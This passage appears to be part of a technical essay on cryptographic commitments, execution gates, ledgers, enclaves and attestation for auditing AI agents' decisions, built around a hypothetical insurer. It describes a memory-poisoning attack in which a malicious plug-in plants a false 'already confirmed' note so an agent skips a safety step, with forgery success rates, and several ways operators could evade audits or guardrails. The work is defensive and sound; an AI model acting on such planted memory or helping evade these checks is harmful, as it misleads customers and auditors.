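payload ≤ claim ≤ intent

The payload is what the agent is about to send, the claim is the limit in its explanation, and the intent is what the user's request allows. If the request allows $100, an agent that claims $100 and sends $1,000 breaks the first inequality because the payload exceeds the claim. An agent that openly claims $1,000 breaks the second because the claim exceeds the intent. This handles the $1,000 payment better than checking the action's name, but it would let through a $60 payment when the agent had committed to exactly $100. To catch that, the gate still has to compare digests.

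Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 96 of which contained a hard contradiction. The full check allowed none of these. A version that accepted any written justification allowed 60, and one that compared the explanation only with the payload allowed 35. They then connected the full check to software that could draft actions but not carry them out. The check blocked all 48 hard cases, and the 20 cases that should have produced drafts did so.

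These results show only that the program follows its own rules, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the expected answers. Their test with real models is more informative. Four models made 224 attempts to write explanations from supplied facts. The outcome was as expected in 71 of 96 first attempts, but in only 66 of 96 after the models received error messages and tried again. Two models each got all 24 of their first attempts right, and another got 7 right. None of the 64 attempts that should have ended in denial led to permission, so the errors would waste Alder's time rather than money. But no action was executed, and the code isn't public.

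For Alder's denial, the server could check that the policy contains an exclusion for slow leaks and that the agent received the current plumber's report. It couldn't check whether the report describes a slow leak unless somebody had already entered that as a fact. Zhu and Wang don't treat a verified explanation as evidence of how the model reasoned.

#### Steps that the agent says it has done

Some false claims come from the agent's memory. Suppose Alder's agent has to confirm a customer's bank details before paying. An attacker who controls a plug-in adds the note "bank details already confirmed" to the agent's memory, and the agent takes the note as its own and skips the step. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) counters this attack with a separate ledger of the steps that the software actually performed. It is a different system from Proof of Execution, despite the similar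 name.

Only the code that performs actions can write to the ledger. Each entry carries an HMAC, a hash that nobody can compute without a secret key:

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

Here a is the step, x is the customer or document it concerns, s is a position number, and mᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's HMAC. When the agent tries to skip a safety step, ordinary code checks the whole chain and looks for an entry with the same a and x. If the code finds none, it performs the step, whatever the agent's memory contains.

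Rahman and Kim tested reworded forgeries on three models from 2024, with 300 trials per model across three scenarios. Without a defence, the forgeries worked 295 times on GPT-4o, 294 times on GPT-4o-mini and 133 times on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. With the ledger, they never worked, and the ledger never blocked a skip that a real entry supported. A filter that looked for suspicious wording stopped almost none of the forgeries. Signatures on the memory entries didn't help either, because the attacker's plug-in was authorised to write entries. Always repeating the step was as safe as using the ledger but saved no work.

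The zero is unsurprising because the model no longer decides whether to skip. Checking a ledger of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 ms, compared with 1.2 seconds for a call to GPT-4o-mini. The time grows with the ledger, though, and reached 150 ms at 100,000 entries. The work has not been peer reviewed. If the code joins an entry's fields without separators, the ledger also has the encoding problem described earlier, and someone who can edit the file could change an entry's subject without changing its HMAC.

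Rahman and Kim's ledger protects only the decisions that Alder connects to it. It is also poor evidence for an outsider, because a customer's lawyer can't check an HMAC without the secret key, and Birch, which has the key, can write any entry it likes. A public-key signature would let the lawyer check entries without the secret key, but Birch could still forge them. Preventing that again requires an outside timestamp.

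### Decisions that go stale

Suppose Alder's agent decides at 10:00 to deny the claim for a slow leak, and the letter waits in a queue until 10:20. At 10:10 the plumber sends a corrected report saying that the pipe burst. The denial still matches a valid commitment from 10:00, so the gate sends it, even though the decision relied on a report that has since been corrected.

Comparing the input digest with the file doesn't detect that a report has been replaced, because the old file is unchanged. *When AI Agents Commit* therefore records both the document's content and the fact that it was the current one for this purpose. When a new report replaces it, the content stays the same but the document is no longer current. The same applies to a certificate withdrawn by its issuer or a manager's revoked approval.

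The paper offers two rules for what the gate should do next. The strict rule, "cognitive serializability", requires a single moment at which the action and everything the model received were valid together. If any of those values or the policy has changed, the gate rejects the action and the agent has to decide again. The weaker rule lets the original action go ahead if a test approved in advance accepts all the current values together.

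The word "together" matters. Suppose an agent wants to order 60 units when 20 are already on order and the limit is 100:

- If the number on order rises to 35, the total is 60 + 35 = 95, which is still under 100.
- If the limit falls to 80 instead, the total is 60 + 20 = 80, which is still allowed.
- If both happen, the total is 95 and the limit is 80, so the gate has to refuse.

A gate that tested each change against the old value of the other would miss this. (The paper's own example has the number on order rising to 45, which doesn't work, because 60 + 45 is already more than 100.)

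Under either rule, the agent needs a new commitment if the current policy requires different approvals from those in the sealed record. The gate is not allowed to add a missing approval. It also rejects a record outside its permitted time window. Each identifier belongs permanently to one sealed record, even if the action never happens, so a revised decision gets a new identifier. Alder should also keep the abandoned record and the reason for abandoning it. Otherwise, Alder may later appear to have prepared two answers.

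I would choose the strict rule for records that are supposed to explain decisions. Under the weaker rule, an order can be acceptable even though the committed reasons refer to a limit that no longer exists. The receipt records both the old and current values, but someone who opens only the commitment would get the wrong explanation.

#### Holding the facts still

Checking the facts just before acting still leaves a short gap in which they can change. For example, a manager might revoke an approval after the gate checks it but before the payment goes through. If the approval sits in the same database as the action, the gate can lock it until the action is permanently recorded. If another organisation controls the approval, *When AI Agents Commit* has that organisation reserve it for this action and promise not to change it until the action is complete. An expiry date alone doesn't stop the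 issuer from withdrawing the approval early.

A prototype for the PostgreSQL database prevented every error that the paper's 28 test histories introduced, and added an average of 3.22 ms to each commit. The designers tested their own system, as Rhodes and Kang did. Getting outside organisations to take part is harder. A plumber won't reserve a report, and an issuer may have to hold a reservation indefinitely if its outcome remains uncertain.

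Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, accepts a small gap between checking facts and acting on them in return for a simpler system. The agent declares a proposed action and receives a random identifier. It then collects signed statements from independent sources, each tied to that identifier and valid for a limited time. For a software release, these might confirm that the tests passed, two people approved the code and a security scan found nothing serious. A gate checks the statements against a fixed policy and either acts or gives the agent a permission that covers only this action. A fact can still change before its statement expires, so statements about facts that change suddenly need very short time limits or another check immediately before the action.

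Zhu and Wang also deny actions whose evidence is out of date. They require every fact to be checked again after a person approves a draft, but they haven't tested this step. Entries in Rahman and Kim's ledger never expire, so bank details confirmed last year would still justify skipping the check today.

A slow timestamp makes this worse, because many more decisions would go stale if Alder had to wait for Bitcoin to confirm a commitment rather than for a signed token.

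### Signed receipts and action references

Gates from different vendors need a common format for recording which action they approved. Farley (2026) proposes one in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes many internet standards. A receipt is a signed JSON record of which tool an agent asked to use, whether the gate allowed it, and when. It may also include a digest of the policy.

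The April 2026 version adds an optional action reference:

action_ref = SHA-256(canonicalize({agentId, actionType, scopeRequired, timestamp}))

If two gates evaluate the same request, their receipts contain the same reference, provided both gates use exactly the same timestamp. An auditor can then match the receipts even if neither gate trusts the other.

The reference doesn't identify the action closely enough for a commitment. It leaves out the tool's arguments, so paying $100 and paying $1,000 produce the same reference if the other four fields match. Another optional field, payload_digest, can cover the full request, and Alder should make it compulsory. But that digest has no secret nonce, so it doesn't hide a short payment request. The draft also lets the field include the first 256 characters of the data, although elsewhere it forbids tool arguments in receipts.

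Payments have their own type of receipt, which includes the amount and currency but not the payee. A gate that relied on it alone could approve a $100 payment to the customer and let the agent send $100 to somebody else.

Receipts contain no nonce or sequence number by default, and Farley suggests rejecting them after 24 hours. During those 24 hours, a gate that accepted a receipt as permission could pay twice on the same receipt unless it kept its own list of used ones. For Alder, a safer reference would be a hash of the commitment's digest, the tool, the full arguments and a single-use identifier.

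The draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and not an IETF standard. The IETF says people should cite such documents only as "work in progress". Farley published another version in August 2026. It is still an independent, informational draft and expires on 2 March 2027.

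## Commitments that are withheld, duplicated or never opened

A timestamp and an execution gate each deal with one record at a time, and neither limits how many records Birch makes. This leaves room for the cheapest attack on the scheme, which needs no flaw in the hash function:

1. At 10:00 on 3 March Birch's agent writes two records for the same claim. One approves it because the pipe burst, and the other denies it because the leak was slow.
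2. Birch adds a different nonce to each record, hashes both and gets a timestamp token for each digest.
3. At 10:05 a manager decides that the customer should get nothing, and Birch sends the denial.
4. In May Birch opens the "deny" record as proof that the agent had decided by 10:00. It deletes the "approve" record.

Both commitments are binding, because neither digest opens to a second text, and the tokens are genuine, because the digests existed before the denial. Stricter timestamps wouldn't help, since Birch would prepare its records earlier. The authority can't warn anyone, because the two digests it received look unrelated and a token doesn't identify the party that requested it. Even a verifier who found the second digest couldn't tell that it concerned the same claim, because a commitment hides its contents until it is opened, which here protects Birch.

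Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger needed MD5 collisions to make one digest match 12 different predictions of an election winner. They could have done much the same under SHA-256 by publishing a separate digest for each prediction and revealing only the correct one, provided nobody knew about the other 11.

The attack also works for a series of decisions. Suppose a trading agent's owner wants to show ten correct forecasts, each "up" or "down". If each forecast has its own commitment, 20 digests are enough. If one commitment has to cover all ten, the owner needs a digest for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which a processor core can compute in about a tenth of a millisecond. The owner can put them in one Merkle tree, pay for a single token, and later open the correct record with a proof of ten digests. The length of the proof shows that the tree may hold about a thousand records, which would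 be odd for a firm that claims to have made one forecast but normal for an insurer.

Longer series eventually take too much computing time. A fast graphics card could prepare all the combinations for 40 forecasts in a few minutes, but 60 would take several years. A claims dispute, however, usually involves one decision, and a language model can write a dozen plausible grounds for denying a claim in a minute or two.

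### One number, one digest

The natural defence is to allow only one commitment per decision. To enforce this, the decision number has to appear both in the record and next to its digest in a register that Birch doesn't control and that rejects a second entry under the same number. Putting the number only in the record isn't enough, because Birch can give both records the number 45.

Birch could then register its spare record as number 46 and call it a test run. But the verifier can see that number 46 belongs to no known claim and can ask Birch to open it. This works only if Birch has to open test runs and abandoned drafts too.

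The scheme is safer if Birch doesn't choose the number. The register could use the reference that the customer received when filing the claim, or Birch could print the digest in the denial letter. The customer then knows which commitment counts, and Birch can't use a spare one instead. Birch can still prepare several records and choose one while writing the letter, so the printed digest shows that the reasons existed before the denial but not that the agent chose them.

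For actions that have no recipient, nocherry's specification has the server report how many commitments the same signing key made in the past hour and the past month. The server signs these counts but never refuses a commitment because of them. The counts might lead a reviewer to ask why a firm with 50 decisions made 100 commitments. But Birch can create a second key for free, and a server that has never seen that key will report a count of one.

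### Silence and lost nonces

Suppose Birch made only one commitment and printed its digest in the letter. The committed reason was "customer has claimed too often", so in May Birch refuses to open it. The verifier can see the digest and a valid date, but not the committed text.

Birch may also say that it has lost the nonce, and the verifier has no way to test whether Birch is hiding it instead. Birch can even hand over a plausible paragraph about slow leaks and say that nobody can check it without the nonce. The verifier would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ nonces to prove that the paragraph is false.

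Protocols for generating random numbers have a similar weakness. Several participants commit to secret numbers, then open and combine them. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) describes the "last revealer attack", in which the last participant to open already knows everyone else's number. That participant can work out the result and stay silent if the result would lose them money. In the basic protocol, one silent participant stops the process. Birch has the same advantage in May, because it knows the text and the customer's complaint before it decides whether to open.

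Alder can make a false claim of a lost nonce harder to believe by deriving every nonce from one master key, for example as HMAC(master key, decision number). An operator that opened records 44 and 46 last week can't plausibly say that it has lost the nonce for 45. But a thief who gets the master key can check guesses about every record.

Penalties can discourage a company from leaving a commitment unopened. The insurance contract could require Birch to pay the claim or forfeit a deposit if it doesn't open the commitment within 30 days. The penalty has to be larger than what Birch gains by withholding the record. If the record would lose Birch a $50,000 lawsuit, a $500 deposit is too small to deter it. Without a penalty clause, the customer depends on the court. US federal courts may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if they find that the party meant to deprive its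 opponent of it, and that intent is hard to show when a nonce is missing.

### Opening without the operator's help

Alder could deposit the text and nonce with an independent escrow holder, such as a law firm, when it commits. The holder has to recompute the digest on arrival, or Alder could deposit nonsense, but then the holder sees every customer's claim. If Alder encrypts the deposit instead, the holder can't check it without a more elaborate proof that the encrypted text matches the digest.

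Alder can also split the decryption key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it. Three dishonest holders could read the claims early, and losing three shares would make the records permanently unreadable.

Time-lock encryption lets people read a text after a chosen date without the holder's help. With the drand beacon, anyone can encrypt a text so that the value drand will publish in a chosen future round serves as the key. Nobody has that value beforehand unless enough of drand's operators collude to compute it early. Once drand publishes it, anyone can decrypt the text, and Alder can't prevent this.

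Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for AI work, uses this method for the ratings its validators give that work. Some validators used to copy others' ratings instead of doing their own. Validators now encrypt their ratings to a future drand round, and the network decrypts them automatically after a delay, so copiers get only old ratings. Validators don't have to return to open their ratings, and they can't withhold any that have become embarrassing.

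Alder's claim files, unlike Bittensor's ratings, aren't meant for publication, so Alder would have to encrypt each record to a regulator's key before applying the time lock. Only the regulator could then read it after the unlock date. Until that date, nobody can check whether Birch encrypted a real record or random bytes. If drand shuts down before the chosen round, nobody can open the record.

An older method, the time-lock puzzle, needs no beacon. It hides the key behind a long calculation in which each step needs the previous result, so extra machines don't speed it up. *Bicorn*, by Choi, Arun and colleagues, uses such a puzzle as a fallback for random-number protocols. Nobody has to solve it unless somebody refuses to open, in which case any party can recover the missing values by solving a single puzzle. The timing would be awkward for insurance records, because a puzzle that takes an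 ordinary computer a year would take a chip ten times as fast about five weeks.

Automatic opening also works against duplicates. If Birch time-locks both its "approve" and "deny" records in a public place, both open on the same day, so Birch would publish only one and keep the other private.

### Deleting a record and resealing the chain

Suppose Birch has a hash-chained log of 1,240 entries and wants to hide entry 1,100. Birch deletes it, renumbers the later entries and recomputes their digests. The result is a valid chain of 1,239 entries, and a verifier who sees only this file can't detect the deletion. Removing the newest entries is even easier because, as the documentation for *arcaeon-ledger*, another logging tool, notes, the remaining entries still verify without any recomputing.

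Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that addresses this with a witness. The package keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. At intervals, the witness, a party outside the operator's control, stores the number of records and the latest hash.

If the witness stored "1,240" and the matching hash on 4 March, Birch's shortened chain fails verification in May. The hash reveals any change to the first 1,240 entries, even if Birch adds a dummy entry to restore the count. If Birch hands over only the first 1,000 entries, the count shows the verifier that exactly 240 are missing. The witness never sees the contents and stores only about 40 bytes per visit.

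The witness can't vouch for anything that Birch deletes between two visits. According to the documentation for *halo-record*, an operator can also omit a record without making the chain inconsistent. The documentation's example command saves the witness's numbers in a local file, which convinces only the operator, since Birch could rewrite that file and the chain together. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service. If operators pay for it, the customer has to trust a firm that Birch pays, much as investors trust a company's auditor. The project is young, and Kuan told Help Net Security that its adopters are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

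### Inclusion and completeness

A Merkle proof establishes inclusion, meaning that a particular record is in the log. The customer's lawyer usually also wants completeness, meaning that nothing relevant is missing. Even a thousand inclusion proofs don't establish completeness, because Birch chooses which records to prove.

Sorting the records in the log's tree by claim number closes part of the gap. Alder can then prove that claim 4,711 has only one record by showing that the records immediately before and after it are for claims 4,710 and 4,712. Somebody has to check that the whole tree is in order, and the proof covers only that tree.

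For the rest, the verifier needs a count from outside the log. If Birch's mail provider delivered 3,050 denials in March and the log contains 3,000 commitments to deny, at least 50 denials went out without a commitment. The comparison requires only the totals, so the customers' letters can stay private.

### Different logs for different people

Birch can also keep two complete logs and show one to its regulator and the other to the customer. Each log has valid signatures and a valid chain, and neither reader, working alone, can detect the other version. If they compare the roots they were given and find that Birch signed two different ones for the same number of entries, the two signatures prove the fraud.

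The witnesses who countersign a transparency log's roots make this comparison routine. An honest witness signs a new root only if it extends the last one that the witness signed, so it never signs two conflicting versions. How much this helps depends on how many signatures the verifier demands. If there are n witnesses and each root needs q signatures, the signers of two conflicting roots overlap in at least 2q − n witnesses, and all of those must be dishonest. With five witnesses:

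| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses Birch needs | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring two signatures doesn't help here, because Birch can show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to two others. Requiring four seems sensible.

The witnesses check that a log only grows. They don't read the records, and they can't know whether Birch runs a second log under another name. Before any dispute, the customer therefore has to learn which log counts, for example from the insurance contract.

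### Letting chance pick the records

An auditor who can't read every record can open a sample, provided that Birch neither chooses the sample nor knows it when it commits. In nocherry's specification, later public randomness makes the choice:

1. Birch submits a list of digests and states what share p of them it will open.
2. The server records the arrival time and waits for the next drand value, which takes at most three seconds.
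3. For a list of up to 20 records, the server computes HMAC-SHA256(drand value, commitment hash ‖ record digest) for each one and reads the first eight bytes as a number v. It selects the record if v < p · 2⁶⁴.
4. For a longer list, it uses the drand value to shuffle the records and takes the first p · n of them, rounded up. With 500 records and p = 10%, that is 50.

Anyone can repeat the calculation and see which records Birch has to open. If k records are bad and p is 10%, the chance that the draw includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.9ᵏ. That is 10% for one bad record, 65% for ten, 90% for 22 and 99% for 44. A random audit will therefore probably detect a widespread practice, but it usually can't settle whether one particular customer was cheated.

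They also expose digests with no text behind them, and duplicates if Birch put both versions on the list. An auditor who opens an "approve" record for a claim that Birch denied will want to know why the record exists.

NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol* encourages people with a single file to commit to it repeatedly, because each commitment gets a fresh draw and another chance of selection. A cheat can use the fresh draws to keep bad records from being selected. If ten of Birch's 500 records are bad, a draw misses all ten about 35% of the time. Birch can submit the same list until that happens, which takes three attempts on average, or less than ten seconds, and then show only the last receipt. The activity counts would reveal the extra attempts unless Birch used a new key for each. So a random audit works only with a rule that Birch may commit to each list once.

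nocherry's specification can't force anyone to open the selected records, and treats opening them as a social expectation. The verifier can at least see exactly which ones are missing. If Birch opens 49 of 50, the missing one deserves more attention than the other 49.

### Anthropic's ledger

The AI company Anthropic has been running a large public experiment with commitments that stay closed for months. It uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the early results in April, when over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so the company published SHA-3 hashes of some of them instead. It promised to replace each hash with the underlying document no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting the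 flaw.

In May Anthropic added a ledger for the whole programme. Its dashboard then counted 1,596 reported vulnerabilities in 281 projects, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, of which it knew that 629 had patches, and the ledger held 7,349 SHA-3-512 digests. It discloses each finding in stages:

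| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | The digest and a commitment date |
| After it has told them | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project, the type of flaw and the committed text |
| Withdrawn before opening | The digest, the commitment date and a note that Anthropic withdrew it |

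Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an opening. The verifier downloads the committed text, a canonical JSON document with sorted field names, and compares its SHA-3-512 digest with the one in the ledger. The listed fields don't include a secret nonce. That is probably safe for complete reports, because a guesser would have to reproduce a long technical description word for word. But Anthropic leaves a field empty if it didn't know or didn't commit the value, and a sparse record is easier to guess and commits Anthropic to less.

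The dashboard gives no total for opened digests, although anyone can count them in the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) has the latest published count by status, from early September. Patrick Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found that 202 of the 2,736 digests (about 7%) were for fixed flaws. He could identify the projects affected, so Anthropic must have opened those digests. Another 2,096 were for flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed, and 191 were for flaws that it had apparently not yet reported. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 digests and marked two as duplicates.

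The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its digests. Anthropic notes that "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A commitment is supposed to replace self-reported dates like this. In a third-party copy of the May dashboard, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the ledger can be used to prove a finding's commitment date. Outsiders can rely only on the first day somebody other than Anthropic saw the digest. Garrity reports that the ledger was not updated between its launch in May and late August, so a digest dated June may not have been public until August.

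The date can affect who deserves credit. Among the opened findings, Garrity found 18 whose flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. If Claude found such a flaw first, an outside timestamp on the digest could have supported that, but Anthropic's own date can't.

Withdrawn entries raise the same problem as Birch's spare record. Anthropic withdraws a commitment if the finding was wrong, if it repeats a known issue, or if somebody edited the details and so created a new hash. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies until the commitment is opened. They can count the withdrawals if, as Anthropic says, it never removes a hash from the ledger, which anyone who saved an earlier copy can check. In September there were more withdrawn commitments than fixed flaws, which led Garrity to question Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. His inference is uncertain because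 withdrawals include edited reports as well as false ones.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was "a big problem". Unopened digests do little to answer this objection, because anyone could publish 7,349 random strings of the right length, and nobody could tell them from digests of real flaws until the openings were published. The maintainers are better placed because they receive the reports and can judge them privately.

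Anthropic delays opening its digests so that users can update their software before attackers learn the details. It follows the software industry's convention of waiting 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch. It's harder to say when a particular digest is overdue. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported in June that ten unopened findings had passed 90 days, but the promise made in April allowed 135. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also permits extensions when a patch is unusually complex to deploy or affects unusually many users. If the 135-day limit applied to the whole ledger without exceptions, Anthropic would have had until 4 October at the latest to open everything it had reported by 22 May. A fixed opening date next to each digest, with a public reason for every extension, would let outsiders tell a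 justified delay from a refusal.

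## Proving which program wrote the committed text

Neither a matching hash nor a signature made with Birch's own key shows who or what wrote the committed text. Suppose Birch opens its only commitment on time, the digest matches, and the timestamp token is older than the denial. A manager could still have typed the paragraph about slow leaks at 9:55, or it could have come from a script that pastes the same paragraph into every file.

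An enclave can prevent Birch from using the key directly. The processor runs one program in an isolated area, and only that program can use the key. If the isolation holds, anything signed with the key went through the program. CPAP's isolation layer depends on this.

### How an enclave signs a commitment

Alder could run its claims program in an enclave like this:

1. Alder publishes the program's source code, so that anyone can build the program and compute its hash.
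2. The processor hashes the program as it loads. This hash is the measurement, and changing one line of code changes it.
3. The program creates a key pair inside the enclave. The private key never leaves.
4. The program requests a remote attestation, which is a signed statement containing the measurement and a digest of the new public key. The hardware signs it with its own attestation key, and a certificate from the manufacturer or cloud provider vouches for that key.
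5. The claim file arrives. The program hashes every document and instruction it receives and puts the digests in the record.
6. The program queries the model, adds the decision, the reasons and a nonce to the record, computes the commitment and signs it.
7. Alder gets a timestamp token and sends the denial.

The verifier then also checks that the attestation key has a valid certificate, that the measurement matches the published program, that the public key matches the one in the attestation, and that the signature on the commitment is valid.

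Alder can also request a fresh attestation for every record and put the record's commitment directly into that attestation. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* warns that most attestation models check a system only when it starts, although an attacker may compromise it later. A fresh attestation gives limited protection against this, because its measurement often still describes the program as it was loaded.

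A large language model also needs a graphics processor. *PAL*M* (2026) pairs a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX with an Nvidia H100. The H100 attests to its own configuration, and the virtual machine has to check that attestation before relying on it. If Alder instead calls a commercial model over the internet, the model runs outside the enclave, and Alder can prove only what response it received.

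The verifier still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, the verifier must trust that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, kept its root keys safe, wrote firmware without exploitable flaws, and issued authentic certificates. But the verifier doesn't have to trust the rest of the cloud provider's software.

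### What a valid attestation leaves open

The primer also warns that attestation proves which code was loaded but doesn't prove that the code is correct. A program that prints "slow leak" for every claim still has a valid measurement. Somebody has to read the source code and check any plug-ins the program accepts after it starts.

An enclave improves on an ordinary gateway, which Birch's manager can bypass. If the program hashes everything it receives and has no other inputs, the manager can't give the model an unlogged instruction. But he can still influence the model through a permitted input. The claim form probably has a field for staff notes, where he can write "looks like a slow leak, recommend denial". The program hashes the note, and every check passes. The customer's lawyer will find the note only if Birch opens the inputs as well as the record, and then has to decide whether it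 was information or an order.

The manager could even put the whole paragraph in the notes and ask the model to use that wording. The attestation would correctly show that the program produced the text, although a person composed it.

Birch can also run the program repeatedly. If the model denies this kind of claim in one run out of ten, Birch needs ten runs on average to get a denial and can discard the other nine. The enclave can't reliably count its own runs, because it loses its memory when it restarts and Birch may restore an old saved state. As with duplicate commitments, the remedy is an outside register that accepts only one digest per claim. The program should register the input digest before it queries the model, so that Birch has used up its entry before it sees the answer.

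### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built an enclave system to prove a narrower claim, that an agent's guardrail ran. A guardrail is software that screens an agent's answers or tool calls, for example for unsafe content. Users can't tell if a developer advertises a guardrail but leaves it switched off. Jin and colleagues put the guardrail inside an AWS Nitro enclave, with a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's traffic. For each answer r to a question x, the wrapper gets an attestation containing the enclave's measurement and Hash(x, r).

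Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should if the hashes and signatures are sound. The enclave added 34% to response times on average, which appears to be the mean of two tests that included every stage. Response times rose from about 2.5 to 3.5 seconds (41%) for short chat questions and from about 17.9 to 22.9 seconds (28%) for answers that needed fact-checking. Creating the attestation took a tenth of a second and checking it took 5 milliseconds. They attribute the rest of the delay to encryption and to the proxies that connect the enclave to the network. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary server that could run the same agent.

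The design keeps the developer's agent private by loading it into the enclave as a secret input after the measurement. At Birch, the agent's prompt could therefore include "deny this customer's claims" without changing the attestation. The language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave and answered through OpenAI's interface. In one version, the agent decides when to request an attestation, and the digest covers only the answer. Birch could then present the reasons for one claim as the reasons for another, unless the text identifies the claim.

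Jin and colleagues insist that their proof does not establish safety. One of the guardrails they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can also practise getting past it.

### Enclave proxies and notarised web transcripts

If the model belongs to another company, Alder can try to prove what that company's server returned. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) builds on *Proofs of Autonomy* but replaces the Agent Card with an identity document for each agent.

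In the first method, an enclave proxy forwards Alder's request to the model's server and signs the exchange. The enclave handles the request in readable form, so anyone who breaks into it can read the customer's claim and Alder's password for the service.

The second method is a notarised web transcript. Alder and an outside notary jointly set up the connection to the model's server using TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser. Neither can complete the connection alone, but only Alder can read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript, and Alder can later show the verifier all or part of the conversation. The server treats the connection as an ordinary one and needs no changes.

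Grigor and colleagues timed both methods with short messages of 500 bytes out and one kilobyte back:

| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Notarised, first message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |
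| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

The proxy added at most 18%. Notarising added about a second or less to the first message but 4.3 to 5.2 seconds to the 32nd, depending on the model, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Grigor and colleagues say the slowdown is typically less than threefold. That fits single decisions like Alder's, but four of the five models were more than three times slower at the 32nd message.

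The limit on outgoing data could be a bigger obstacle for an insurer. In the tests, the public notary accepted 4 kilobytes per session, or roughly 700 words, and the researchers' own notary accepted 64 kilobytes. A scan of a plumber's report would usually exceed both limits.

Grigor and colleagues recommend proxies for public data and transcripts for anything secret. Their demonstration trading agent fetches market prices through a proxy and notarises the model's decisions. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds through a proxy.

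They also describe trusting a notary as a strictly weaker assumption than trusting an enclave. This holds for secrecy, because the notary never sees the text. It is less convincing for honesty, because a notary that cooperates with Birch can sign a conversation that never took place. The verifier should therefore reject a notary that Birch runs or chose alone. Running the notary inside an enclave made a 32-message session about 12% slower.

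Because Birch can hide parts of a transcript, it could withhold its standing instructions as a trade secret and include the manager's order among them. The identity document can prevent this by fixing the exact template for requests, but the verifier then has to see enough of the request to compare it with the template. VET also doesn't guarantee that a transcript is recent, so Birch could reuse an old one. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or random beacon values.

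### The TRACE specification

Alder's attestation would have a different format on Intel, AMD and Amazon hardware, so a verifier would need separate software for each. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and presented it in June 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of the specification.

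A TRACE record is one signed file. According to PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's page on the Python package index, its fields include the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a digest of the model's weights |
| Runtime | The type of enclave and the measurement |
| Policy | A digest of the rules and whether the software enforced them |
| Data class | How sensitive the data were |
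| Tool transcript | A digest of the agent's tool calls and how many there were |
| Appraisal | The result of an outside service's check of the attestation |
| Transparency | The record's entry in a public log |

The first version of TRACE supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the Nvidia H100. TRACE consists mostly of existing standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) lists RFC 9711 for the outer format, RFC 9334 for the roles of the parties, and a draft called SCITT for the public log.

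TRACE's fields don't include a decision or the reasons for it, so a TRACE record would supplement Alder's commitment. Alder could link the two by signing the commitment with the key named in the TRACE record. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet also can't check the weights digest, because it never receives the weights. The project's example record gives a digest for a Claude model, and such a company would have to trust Anthropic that the digest is correct.

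OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said of AI agents in Infosecurity Magazine that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". But according to the project's own documentation, as reported by Mboizi (2026) in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, TRACE doesn't protect an enclave against side-channel attacks, record the model's chain of thought, or prove that the model's decisions were correct.

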